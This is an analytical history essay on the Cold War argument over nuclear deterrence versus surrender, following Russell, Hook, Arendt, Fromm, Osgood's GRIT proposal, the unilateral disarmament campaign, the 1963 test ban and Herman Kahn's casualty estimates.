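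Jaspers's comparison works best if total rule is complete and permanent. If some freedom survives in private, or can return after a few generations, the bomb threatens much more than total rule does. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist and a former student of Jaspers, raised a related doubt in Partisan Review. She traced "better dead than red" to an ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that people who lose their freedom also lose their human nature. She did not think anyone in the debate could honestly say they believed this.

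Hook answered that a worldwide communist tyranny might be very hard to end. He observed that the resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or hostile to him, and a communist world would contain none. Communist police also set up their own underground movements to trap real opponents. Above all, Hook thought that a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order any region to hand over its resistance fighters or be wiped out. The people who had urged disarmament to save lives would then have the same reason to urge handing the fighters over.

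This is a good argument against relying on armed revolt. It is weaker against the possibility that the rulers would change, since dictators die, their successors quarrel, and officials stop believing in the system. Hook expected something like this in the Soviet Union. He hoped that the peoples of the communist world would in time win their own freedom, but he thought a strong free society outside Soviet borders would help by unsettling the regime and encouraging its subjects. On his view, then, Soviet rule could well end while part of the world remained free, but might not end if it became worldwide. The Soviet collapse in 1991 does not show that he was wrong, because the West had remained outside Soviet control.

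Hook also doubted that surrender would bring survival. He wrote that the Chinese communists, if they got nuclear weapons, were unlikely to be as peaceful towards Moscow as the West had been. People who surrendered to avoid a nuclear war could therefore die in one between communist states, ending up, in his phrase, "both Red and Dead". Soviet and Chinese troops did fight on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, but the fighting stayed small.

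Hook could fairly say that surrender would turn out badly whether it led to a war between communist powers or to an unbreakable tyranny. But he could not count both dangers against it at full weight, because each makes the other less likely. If Moscow had a nuclear monopoly, it could crush resistance anywhere, but no communist rival could fight it with nuclear weapons. If China had them too, a nuclear war would be possible, but so would an escape from Moscow's control.

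### Was the West facing that choice?

Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He said that the West had so far done neither, and that the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed on disarmament with proper controls. Some people who were more worried than Hook about the arms race agreed with him on this point. *Quick and the Dead* (1958), an editorial in the ethics journal Worldview, had also denied that civilisation faced a simple choice between war and surrender, and expressed hope in imaginative diplomacy.

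Hook argued that Soviet leaders did not want war because they believed they could triumph without one. He thought they were unsure of the loyalty of their own people and even less sure of the nations they held captive, so they would attack only if they expected an easy victory. He was therefore confident that there would be no all-out war as long as the West had the strength and the will to resist.

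Norman Podhoretz, the editor of Commentary, started from almost the same reading but reached a different policy. He thought Khrushchev wanted to spread communism by any means short of nuclear war, but he feared that the Russians would provoke a war without meaning to, by imposing "one frustration too many" on the Americans. He listed Cuba, Laos, Berlin and, soon, South Vietnam as places where the American right would see humiliation. He would happily have taken the risks of a disarmed world over those of deterrence, even if inspection were only fairly adequate and the Soviets had superior conventional forces.

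Podhoretz had found a gap in Hook's argument. Hook gave good reasons why Moscow would not deliberately start a war it expected to lose, but they had little bearing on a war that neither side intended. Russell's letter of January 1958 had assumed that neither government wanted a nuclear war. He gave priority to stopping hydrogen-bomb tests and the constant flights of armed bombers because he thought these could lead to one by accident.

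The peace Hook pointed to had also been short. The Soviet Union had tested a full hydrogen bomb only six years earlier. Even if the annual probability of nuclear war were 5%, the chance of avoiding one would be about 74% over six years, but only about 13% over forty. Hook was right that the choice between nuclear war and Soviet domination had not yet arisen, but six years without a nuclear war could not show that it never would.

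### Preferring and announcing

Hook thought it "criminal folly" to say that if the Soviet Union refused reasonable controls, the West should disarm even if that led to communism everywhere. Saying this removes the Soviet leaders' reason to accept the controls, because they can gain far more by refusing them. A government that announced it would give in to a nuclear threat would also make the threat less risky for the Soviet leaders, who could expect to get what they demanded without having to fight.

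This objection can be correct even if Russell ranked the two outcomes correctly. Parents may be willing to pay any ransom for a kidnapped child and still be wise not to say so publicly in advance. Similarly, someone could believe that communist rule was better than extinction and that the West should never announce that it would surrender.

The harm an announcement does depends on who makes it. Suppose Soviet leaders thought a war would be nine times as bad for them as a Western surrender would be good. On average, a threat would benefit them only if they thought the chance of Western resistance was below 10%. Deterrence could therefore work even if many citizens preferred to surrender, as long as Moscow was unsure what their government would do. Russell held no office and commanded no forces. Moscow might have learned something about British opinion from his views, but it could learn more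 from Gallup's 1961 poll of the British. Hook's argument is much stronger against a party with a real chance of governing than against a philosopher writing in a magazine.

Announcing that one will resist also carries risks. In the symposium's last contribution, the sociologist Dennis Wrong described how leaders stir up belligerence at home to convince the enemy that they will resist, and then come under pressure from it themselves. Wrong did not believe that politicians could keep acting as if nuclear war were a possible means to their ends and remain determined to avoid it. But he accepted part of Hook's case, that disarmament would be hard to achieve as long as communist leaders thought they could gain by making others fear nuclear war more than they did themselves.

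If Western statements affect what Moscow will try, as Hook argued, a writer on his side has a reason to sound more willing to fight, and more hopeful about surviving, than he is. Hook may have been sincere, but readers who accepted this argument had some reason to discount the rest of what he said about war.

According to *Civil Defense*, an article on the debate over shelters, George Kennan told the New York Times Magazine that it was better to be "Red than dead". But his policy of containment was meant to avoid both Soviet domination and nuclear war. *Civil Defense* objected that the United States had shown the choice to be false by staying free and avoiding nuclear war. That is a fair defence of containment, but it does not show which disaster Kennan should have preferred if containment failed.

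### Is survival the highest good?

Hook believed that in the Cold War, as in the fight against Hitler, the West was defending "the freedom to say 'no' to tyranny" and the freedom to be different. He wrote that if fear of a nuclear holocaust justified giving in to Moscow, people who had died horribly fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that the survivors found tolerable. He admired the Jews who died fighting in the Warsaw Ghetto, and thought history showed that submission could lead to as many deaths as resistance.

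Arendt thought this kind of comparison overlooked a difference. She wrote that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity was "a very different matter" from risking the existence of the human species for the same purposes. The soldiers who died fighting Hitler left behind people who could benefit. *To the Summit*, published in Worldview in February 1958, had attributed a similar view to her, that a person may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

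Hook tried to answer this point by saying that the wartime dead would not have fought if they had known the survivors would later surrender. Perhaps some would not have. But they secured some years of freedom for a large part of Europe, and a war with no survivors could secure none for anyone.

Russell also made a separate argument about consent. In the passage of *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that The Harvard Crimson found most extreme, he conceded that abstract argument could hardly refute the view that no world at all would be better than a communist one, or than a capitalist one. But he thought that people who held such a view should question their right to impose it on everyone else by "the infliction of the death penalty upon all of them". Hook could reply that surrender would also impose something dreadful on people who had not agreed to it. But the two impositions are not equal,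 because someone who would rather die than live under communism could go on resisting after a surrender, at terrible risk, while someone who would rather live could do nothing after an extinction.

At least one prominent person held the view that Russell was attacking. In a passage of his autobiography reprinted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he recalled a BBC discussion around 1960 in which Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, said she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its succumbing to communism. Russell, who was horrified, was recounting her words from memory.

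Hook seldom had to go that far, because he did not accept that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that all life and civilisation would perish, and said that the result would depend largely on what people did. He was right that extinction was uncertain, but Russell's argument depended only on extinction being possible. If extinction is fifty times as bad as communist rule, a war with a one-in-ten chance of causing it is five times as bad as communist rule, even without counting deaths in a war that leaves survivors.

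Hook argued that if war was sure to destroy mankind, nothing could justify it, however free the West was and however cruel its enemy. Opponents of nuclear weapons therefore gained nothing by adding that the West was not so free, or that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin, since they would not have resisted Stalin either. This argument works against someone who regards extinction as certain and infinitely bad, but not against someone who regards it as a risk, because the harm of communist rule then helps determine how large a risk is worth taking to prevent it.

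Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* criticised people who assumed that survivors of a nuclear war would find recovery not much harder than Japan had after 1945. Japan had drawn on the parts of the country that the bombing had spared and on American help. After a general nuclear war, there might be no undamaged power to send help.

### Writers who refused both slogans

Several contributors thought the slogans made people argue badly. Arendt wrote that choosing between them was like trying to square the circle, and she found "reckless optimism" on both sides. She suspected that those who said "better dead than red" privately thought the losses might be smaller than some people feared and that civilisation would survive. She also suspected that those who said "better red than dead" privately thought slavery would not be so bad and freedom would not vanish forever.

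Hook thought that civilisation could survive a nuclear war, and Russell thought that a tyranny might not last. Both claims are reasonable, but each man was more willing to doubt the worst case when considering the danger he feared less.

The novelist Mary McCarthy came closest to embracing one of the slogans. She wrote that the ordinary man, given a free choice, would prefer a harsh life under communism to death in a thermonuclear holocaust. If he lived, he could agitate, get arrested and go to Siberia, and if the authorities eventually shot him, his death would at least have some meaning. She and Hook both admired people who resisted tyranny, but she thought a communist world would leave more room for resistance than nuclear war would. She was probably wrong about the ordinary American, since most Americans in Gallup's October 1961 poll chose war over communist rule.

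The poet Robert Lowell objected more to killing than to dying. Lowell wrote that no nation should possess nuclear bombs or retaliate with them, and that "we should rather die than drop our own bombs". Neither slogan covers this view, since both concern only the fate of the speaker's own side, not of the people it would bomb. The poet Stanley Kunitz thought the issues could justify a nuclear war only to someone who believed that the way to defend a civilisation was to destroy it. Kunitz wanted to start with very modest, even token, agreements, so that peace could have its own form of escalation.

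In *Nuclear Morality* (1962), a letter in the next issue, a reader argued that it was wrong to enter a war intending to use nuclear weapons first, because mutual destruction would preserve neither freedom nor communism. The reader thought that if conventional forces could not stop a communist advance, the West should accept that it was temporarily weaker. This would have meant giving up the nuclear threat that protected places such as Berlin, and perhaps losing them, but not accepting Soviet rule everywhere.

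Irving Howe, a socialist critic, rejected both slogans. He opposed the anti-communist crusade because it might lead to nuclear war, and the campaign for unilateral disarmament because its supporters made little effort to estimate how their proposals would affect the balance of power. He wanted the United States to refrain from nuclear testing whatever other nations did, and he was inclined to support phased disarmament by the West. Howe admitted that a choice between nuclear war and Soviet domination might conceivably come, but he thought it pointless to make that choice in advance while other options remained.

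That advice was sensible for a writer, but a government would find it harder to follow. With missiles minutes away, a president would have almost no time to decide what freedom was worth. He would rely on plans and standing orders that other people had written earlier, which already contained a provisional answer to that question.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Russell and Hook disagreed about both facts and values. They differed on how likely a nuclear war was if both sides kept their weapons, how likely such a war was to end the human race, and whether a communist world would be peaceful or permanent. Whether talk of surrender would make Soviet leaders bolder is also a factual question, though hard to test. On values, they disagreed about how bad an unfree life is, how much the survival of the species matters beyond the lives of those who would die, and whether anyone may risk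 the lives of people who have not consented.

Wrong saw that slogans about the two outcomes did not amount to a policy. He thought "better red than dead" would probably mean, in practice, accepting near-certain communist world domination in return for a probable respite of a few decades from the threat of nuclear war, at least until the communist powers fell out. He asked instead how to balance the risk of war against the risk of communist expansion. He suspected that the arms race had reached, or would soon reach, a point where the West could reduce the risk of war only by increasing the risk of communist expansion.

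Invented figures can illustrate how much of Russell and Hook's disagreement could be settled by facts. Suppose that, over several decades, unilateral disarmament carries a 60% risk of communist domination and deterrence carries none.

| Whose estimates | War risk under deterrence | War risk after disarming | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Hook's | 2% | 2% | none |
| In between | 20% | 5% | 4 |
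| Close to Russell's | 90% | 10% | 0.75 |

On estimates like Hook's, disarming does not reduce the risk of war, because communist states may fight each other. Even someone who thinks war a thousand times worse than domination should keep the deterrent. On estimates like Russell's, the deterrent is worth keeping only for someone who thinks domination at least a third worse than nuclear war, as Eleanor Roosevelt apparently did. The choice depends on values only in the middle row, where someone should keep the weapons if they think war three times as bad as domination, but give them up if they think it ten times as bad.

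## The campaign for unilateral disarmament, 1957–1963

Campaigners used the term "unilateral disarmament" for three different policies, though Russell and Hook argued about it as if it were one. A person could support any of the three and reject the others. Some campaigners wanted Britain to give up its own hydrogen bomb while the United States kept its weapons. Others wanted the whole West to disarm, whatever the Soviet Union did. The most cautious wanted the United States to make small reductions on its own and see whether the Soviet Union responded.

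Critics often responded to modest proposals by arguing against full Western disarmament. In *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia*, published in Christianity Today, the retired navy chaplain H. H. Lippincott attacked the American campaign for "A Sane Nuclear Policy", which mainly wanted an international end to nuclear tests. He wrote that if the West stopped all further nuclear development, the Soviet Union would automatically have a monopoly and would soon turn the United States into a satellite. But the United States would still have had the several thousand nuclear weapons it had already built.

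### Britain's bomb

In April 1957 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, published a White Paper that based the country's defence on the threat of nuclear retaliation. It admitted that Britain could not adequately protect its people from a nuclear attack. Many on the left of the opposition Labour Party expected their leading figure, Aneurin Bevan, to oppose the bomb. Instead he told the party conference that October that giving it up would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". The novelist J. B. Priestley answered him in the New Statesman, and readers' response helped bring about the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which held its first public meeting in London in February 1958, with Russell as its president. That Easter thousands joined a march from London to the weapons research centre at Aldermaston.

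Earlier British peace campaigns had suffered from their association with communism. Barnett and Smith find in *'Peace with a Capital P'* that this stigma lessened once people began to fear the hydrogen bomb, and that CND, once founded, became the movement's dominant group.

CND's supporters argued that the British bomb added little to American strength, made Britain a target and encouraged other countries to build their own. They thought others might follow if Britain renounced its bomb. The historian Barraclough (1958), in *Redressing the Balance*, thought little of the official theory of deterrence but saw "no possibility whatever" of demonstrating that British disarmament would affect any other power. He therefore considered British disarmament secondary and preferred to begin by separating the two sides' forces in Europe. France tested a bomb in February 1960, and a British renunciation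 might not have prevented this, since President Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb partly to avoid depending on the Americans.

The claim about targets led CND to oppose more than the British bomb. As long as American bombers and missiles stood on British airfields, Soviet planners had reason to strike Britain whether or not it had weapons of its own. A government that wanted Britain off the target list had to remove the American bases too, and perhaps leave NATO. Time reported that seventy Labour MPs backed a group opposed to the new American missiles. When Sandys told the House of Commons that if Russia launched an all-out attack, the Western allies would have to strike back with nuclear weapons or submit "to defeat and occupation", MPs from the group shouted "Suicide".

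In April 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, the missile meant to carry the British bomb. That summer Labour's leaders accepted that Britain should leave the strategic deterrent to the Americans. This conceded much of CND's original demand, and the party's quarrel was now mostly about bases and NATO.

At the Labour Party conference in Scarborough in October 1960, the engineering union proposed that Britain renounce the testing, manufacture, stockpiling and basing of all nuclear weapons on its territory. The motion passed by about 400,000 votes out of some 6.2 million. A motion from the transport workers, rejecting any defence policy that relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons, passed by only 43,000. Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, had pressed the unilateralists to say whether they wanted Britain to leave NATO. Expecting to lose, he promised to "fight and fight and fight again"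 to save the party, and most Labour MPs continued to support him.

A year later, at Blackpool, the conference backed Gaitskell's policy by well over two to one. Both results owed much to the block vote, by which a union delegation cast one vote for each of the hundreds of thousands of members it represented. Gaitskell's supporters had organised within the unions, and several large ones changed sides, including the engineers. Public opinion may have moved much less than the votes did in both years. The Blackpool conference also voted against a base for American Polaris submarines in Scotland, so some delegates who accepted NATO still opposed the base.

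### Disarming the West

According to Keyes (1981), in *Strategic Non-Violent Defense*, the White Paper appalled Stephen King-Hall, a retired naval commander and former MP, because it left Britain with nothing except retaliation. He presented an alternative in a lecture at the Royal United Service Institution in October 1957 and in a book, *Defence in the Nuclear Age*, the following March. He asked for a Royal Commission to study whether Britain, with its allies if possible, could give up all its nuclear weapons and most of its conventional forces, and train civilians to resist an occupation without violence.

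King-Hall thought a way of life, above all individual freedom, was worth defending more than territory. An enemy army could occupy a country without destroying its way of life. Occupiers need local people to run offices, teach children, drive trains and collect taxes. If enough people refuse, the occupiers lose more than they gain, and a rival who foresees this has less reason to invade. Randle (1994), in *Civil Resistance*, gives the example of German-occupied Norway, where the collaborator Vidkun Quisling could not bring Nazi indoctrination into the schools because the teachers collectively refused to cooperate. King-Hall also opposed the Soviet system, and Barraclough complained that his aim of destroying communism, as well as defending the West against it, would make negotiation with Moscow harder.

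The wartime record supports only part of King-Hall's plan. According to Randle, civil resistance helped to defeat the Nazi attempt to impose one ideology on Europe, but the resisters did not try to free their countries this way because they expected the Allied armies to do it. If the whole West disarmed, resisters would have no such armies to rely on. Randle also accepts that unarmed resistance can rarely stop an invasion. It could deter one only if the invader believed it would work, and no country had a prepared system of resistance that could give an invader reason to believe this.

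Keyes replies that nobody has fought a planned, controlled nuclear war either. This is a good answer to strategists who expected to fight and win a nuclear war, but a weaker one to people who relied on deterrence, since they hoped never to fight. King-Hall did not get his Royal Commission, and CND did not seriously take up his ideas.

King-Hall based his argument on how much a nuclear war would destroy, especially on a small and crowded island. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm looked more closely at what Moscow would do to a disarmed opponent in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", an essay in the 1960 *Arms Control* issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Fromm conceded that neither superpower would disarm completely in the near future, but thought that working through the argument would help people escape fixed habits of mind. Few Americans went even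 that far, but W. H. Ferry, a former newspaperman, advocated unilateral disarmament in a letter to his local paper in California in January 1960. A Quaker organisation later published his address on the subject as a pamphlet.

Fromm believed that each superpower might go to war mainly because it feared an attack by the other. If one disarmed, he argued, the other would lose that fear, and most of the danger of war would disappear. He saw little other reason for the Soviet Union to attack. It did not need conquest economically, he wrote, because a rise of 2 or 3 percent in productivity would bring it more than any war could. He thought its rulers were no longer revolutionaries, and compared their use of Marx to the Renaissance popes' use of Christ. If they occupied Western Europe or the United States, he argued, they would have to use tanks against protesting workers, which would encourage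 revolt in the satellite states and perhaps in the Soviet Union itself.

Soviet leaders had sent tanks against workers in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and their bloc had held together. But they had done it to keep countries they already controlled, and taking France or Britain would have been a far larger undertaking. Fromm admitted that the Soviet Union might use its military superiority to expand in Asia and Africa, but he doubted that the United States would start a thermonuclear war to prevent that even if it stayed armed.

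Fromm gave no percentages. He wrote that his assumptions might all be wrong, but that the chance of this was much smaller than the chance that the arms race would end civilisation. To illustrate his claim with invented figures, a continued arms race might carry a 50% risk of nuclear war over several decades and no risk of domination, while disarming might carry a 5% risk of war and a 10% risk of domination. The break-even ratio would then be 10/45, or about 0.2, so the deterrent would be worth keeping only for someone who thinks Soviet domination more than four and a half times as bad as nuclear war.

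Fromm argued more convincingly that the risk of domination was low than that the risk of war was high. He relied largely on other people's forecasts for the risk of war. One came from the strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured neither disarmament nor complacency and thought the world very unlikely to survive several decades of an uncontrolled arms race. Fromm also accused his opponents of reasoning like paranoiacs, who cling to a belief because nobody can prove it impossible. He said people should ask what the Soviet Union would probably do, not what it might conceivably do. But a small chance of a very great harm can be worth guarding against, and Fromm needed that principle himself because nuclear war in any given year was also unlikely.

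He also argued that the West would lose its freedom even if deterrence worked, because living for decades under the threat of destruction would make people frightened and callous and give the state ever more power. Eisenhower had worried in 1953 that the cost of the contest might lead to dictatorship. Both men were too pessimistic on this point, since Western countries remained democracies through another thirty years of the arms race.

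### Osgood's graduated reductions

As a practical step, Fromm recommended a plan that Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Osgood published it in articles beginning in 1959 and in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. In ordinary disarmament talks, each side offered a concession only if the other guaranteed one in return. Neither trusted the other's guarantees, so both waited. Osgood wanted one side to move first.

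Fromm's essay and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) both quote Osgood's rules. Put together as a procedure, they run roughly as follows:

1. The United States chooses a step that puts it at a real military disadvantage, though not a crippling one, and that Soviet leaders will recognise as making them safer. The step must not increase the danger to the American homeland.
2. It announces the step publicly beforehand, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension, and says what kind of response it would welcome. It does not make the step depend on a promise to respond.
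3. It carries out the step.
4. If the Soviet Union responds, the next step can be riskier. If not, the United States keeps making small ones for a considerable time, in different fields and places, even if there is trouble elsewhere.

Fromm doubted that anyone could fully meet the condition about the homeland, because weakening one side's forces always strengthens the other's to some extent. His own examples included sharing scientific information, stopping atomic tests, withdrawing troops and closing a base. He also listed ending German rearmament, which West Germans would have considered a large step.

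The first rule requires a disadvantage because it makes the step believable. Suppose Soviet leaders think there is a 20% chance that Washington sincerely wants to end the arms race. If a sincere government would take a step that puts it at a disadvantage half the time, and an insincere one only a tenth of the time, then seeing the step should raise their estimate to about 56%. If the step carries no disadvantage, both kinds of government are equally likely to take it, and the estimate stays at 20%. The step therefore has to be large enough to persuade Soviet leaders while still being safe for the United States, and such a step may not always exist.

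A 1960 working paper, reprinted in The Harvard Crimson's *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, also called for American initiatives "by acts and not proposals", but it began by rejecting deterrence and listed the destruction of thermonuclear weapons among its first examples. Osgood's plan did not require rejecting deterrence at the outset. The economist Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, took deterrence as the foundation of American security and wanted arms control to make it steadier by protecting each side's ability to retaliate.

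### Blackmail, allies and bargaining power

Jerome Wiesner, who soon became Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in the foreword to the same issue of Daedalus that the Western allies could not safely end the arms race by acting alone. The objections to acting alone apply much more strongly to some of the three proposals than to others.

Blackmail was the greatest danger if the whole West disarmed. Fromm had argued that the Soviet Union would not want to occupy Western Europe, but with a nuclear monopoly it could get its way by threats alone, as Hook had warned. King-Hall's civilians could refuse to work for an occupier, but their refusal would not protect them from a missile attack. The mathematician Donald Brennan allowed in Daedalus that complete disarmament and non-resistance might possibly preserve people's lives, but he thought them very unlikely to preserve people's political system or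 standard of living.

Disarmers could point out that the United States had gained little from its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s. American restraint may well explain part of this, and Hook cited the American offer to give up the monopoly as proof of the West's good intentions. The American stockpile was also tiny. A Soviet government with hundreds of hydrogen bombs and no nuclear opponent would have had far more to threaten with, so the 1940s give only weak reassurance about a Soviet monopoly.

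If Britain alone disarmed, American weapons would still threaten the Soviet Union, and blackmail would be much less of a worry. Most NATO members had no bomb, and Denmark and Norway refused to station nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime. But this defence of the British proposal relies on the American threat, which CND's supporters were unwilling to rely on. Gaitskell's question about NATO was therefore a good one. If Britain stayed in the alliance, nuclear weapons would still protect it. Leaving would make Britain less likely to be dragged into a war but would weaken its allies. Some unilateralists accepted this and argued for neutrality.

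Later events give some support to Bevan's worry about bargaining power. Britain was one of the three countries that negotiated the test ban in Moscow in July 1963, and it probably would not have been included without a bomb. Russell's 1958 idea of trading Britain's bombs for an agreement against their spread would have used that bargaining power rather than given it up for nothing. Osgood's steps would have given up very little American bargaining power, because the United States would have kept most of its weapons until the Soviet Union had begun to reduce its own.

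### The testing moratorium

The nuclear powers suspended testing from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop unilaterally. The United States and Britain carried out the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. When talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, the Western powers suspended testing, and the Soviet Union followed after two more explosions in early November.

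The talks made slow progress, partly because the science changed. In Daedalus, the political scientist William Fox wrote that Soviet and Western scientists had agreed in 1958 on what monitoring a ban would need, but that American underground tests later that year made their analysis obsolete. Meanwhile the moratorium continued without inspectors. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. In February 1960 France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb.

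At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It set off more than fifty devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded, of about fifty megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the next April.

Hook took this as proof of Soviet duplicity. A test series on that scale needs months of preparation, so Moscow must have been preparing while it claimed to observe the moratorium. He concluded that disarmament needed controls, and for large cuts in weapons he was surely right. If one side secretly kept its bombs while the other destroyed its own, the honest side would learn of it too late. But the moratorium was a small, reversible step, and its failure did about as little harm as could be expected.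 The United States had lost only some months of test data, still had much the larger arsenal, and could respond at once. The moratorium also spared the world nearly three years of fallout from the superpowers' tests.

Osgood spoke to Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, about six weeks after the Soviet tests began. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the arms race gave grounds for hope because it showed that the great powers were geared to respond to each other. The American return to testing was one such response. However, mutual build-ups are poor evidence that mutual reductions would follow, because ignoring a threat puts a government in danger, while it can ignore a concession and still keep the benefit.

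### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

Kennedy gave a better test of Osgood's idea on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University in Washington, he called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a "hotline" for emergencies. In July they and Britain completed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which came into force in October. Russia Matters reports that over the following months each side announced cuts in its fissile material production and military spending, and modest troop withdrawals from the front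 lines in Central Europe.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's article on these events, "The Kennedy Experiment", found that the Soviet Union responded to the gestures and then offered initiatives of its own. This put Washington in a difficult position, because it had to respond in turn or weaken the new mood. By the autumn the exchange was slowing down. The administration feared that hopes were running too high, and an election year was approaching. West Germany also objected more and more bitterly, because it depended on the American deterrent and could be alarmed even by small steps that hardly affected it.

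Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear policy, accepts most of Etzioni's reading in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), but thinks Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson. Bunn also says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Kennedy could have known the book without planning a campaign around it, but if he had no further steps planned, the events of 1963 tested only the first step of Osgood's strategy.

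It is also uncertain how much the speech contributed to the treaty. Waging Nonviolence (2013) credits the treaty to Kennedy's initiatives. Yet the Hoover Institution recounts that a complete test ban had been an American aim since 1958, and Kennedy had adopted it by April 1961. He also announced in the speech that Moscow had already agreed to host new talks. The strongest evidence that something had changed is that the Soviet Union rejected a ban on all but underground tests that the United States and Britain offered in August 1962, then accepted much the same terms eleven months later. The speech may have helped, but so may fear after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China, and the large test series that both superpowers had finished in 1962, which left them less to learn from further tests.

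The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed testing to continue underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but neither side gave up a weapon it wanted to keep. The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and this treaty the outstanding example.

### Why nobody tested full disarmament

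These events show that the superpowers could exchange modest concessions, and that either might stop when it saw an advantage in doing so. They provide almost no evidence of what Moscow would have done to a disarmed West. Britain kept its bomb, and in December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell it Polaris missiles. No American government considered giving up the deterrent.

The experience of smaller countries does not show how unilateral disarmament would have turned out. Finland and Austria governed themselves without nuclear weapons, but Soviet leaders had to consider how the armed Western alliance nearby would react if they moved against either country. The closest thing to a trial of King-Hall's plan was in Czechoslovakia in August 1968, when crowds resisted a Soviet-led invasion without weapons. Randle credits them with deterring would-be collaborators in the Communist Party from forming a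 client government. But within eight months a more compliant leader had replaced the reformers, and Soviet troops stayed for more than twenty years. The resistance was improvised, and Gene Sharp, the leading American theorist of non-violent action, does not count improvised resistance as a trial of a prepared defence.

A Western government could not have made a cautious start on full disarmament either. A government that had stopped testing could resume within two weeks, as the United States did in 1961. But if it had dismantled its arsenal and then found that Fromm was wrong about Soviet intentions, it would have had to rebuild under the threat of attack from a Soviet Union that still had nuclear weapons.

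## Herman Kahn and the war planners on acceptable deaths

Herman Kahn was a physicist who became a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He thought that some nuclear wars would be many times worse than others, and that a government's preparations could determine which kind its people suffered. Russell, Hook and the disarmers mostly treated nuclear war as a single disaster that would either happen or not. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn estimated how many Americans might die and how long the country would need to recover.

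### Kahn's table

Kahn headed one table in the book "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States".

| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people, so in the worst case almost nine in ten would die. As the Hoover Institution points out, many people at the time believed that nuclear war would wipe out mankind, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Kahn replied that a war that killed 20 million Americans would be horrible, but would leave 60 million more alive than one that killed 80 million. He argued that shelters and better defences were worth paying for if they could make that difference.

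Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He answered that, with adequate preparations, a nuclear war "would not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005).

Kahn based his recovery estimates on dividing the country in two. The largest fifty or so metropolitan areas might be destroyed, but he thought the remaining towns and countryside could rebuild them in about ten years. In his table, the recovery time stays close to half a year per million dead in every row, which suggests that he chose round numbers to illustrate a pattern rather than calculating each one.

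The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project, reviewed the book for *The Spectator*. Peierls (1961), in *Agonising Misappraisal*, accepted Kahn's arithmetic but did not believe his assumptions. Kahn assumed that output would fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, so that a missing part or material would rarely stop a whole industry. He also assumed that the government could still ration food and petrol. He had studied fallout, physical destruction and casualties as if each occurred alone. Kahn admitted that if they all occurred together, "one cannot help but have some doubts".

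As a precedent for fast recovery, Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt within six years, according to extracts in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). But the Soviet government and the factories beyond the Urals had kept working throughout that war, so Kahn's estimates are more believable for a war that killed a few million than for one that killed 80 million. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for the US Congress, concluded that it seemed impossible to calculate whether there could be a genuine recovery at all.

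### The price of defending Europe

Kahn needed these numbers because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The promise was fairly safe while Soviet forces could not hit American cities. By 1960 they could, and Christian Herter, the secretary of state, had told senators that he could not conceive of a president starting an all-out nuclear war unless the United States was in danger of devastation. In a magazine article that year, Kahn warned that unless something changed, the country might soon be unwilling to accept Soviet retaliation, whatever the provocation. He wrote that this would amount to a non-aggression treaty with Moscow, with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance".

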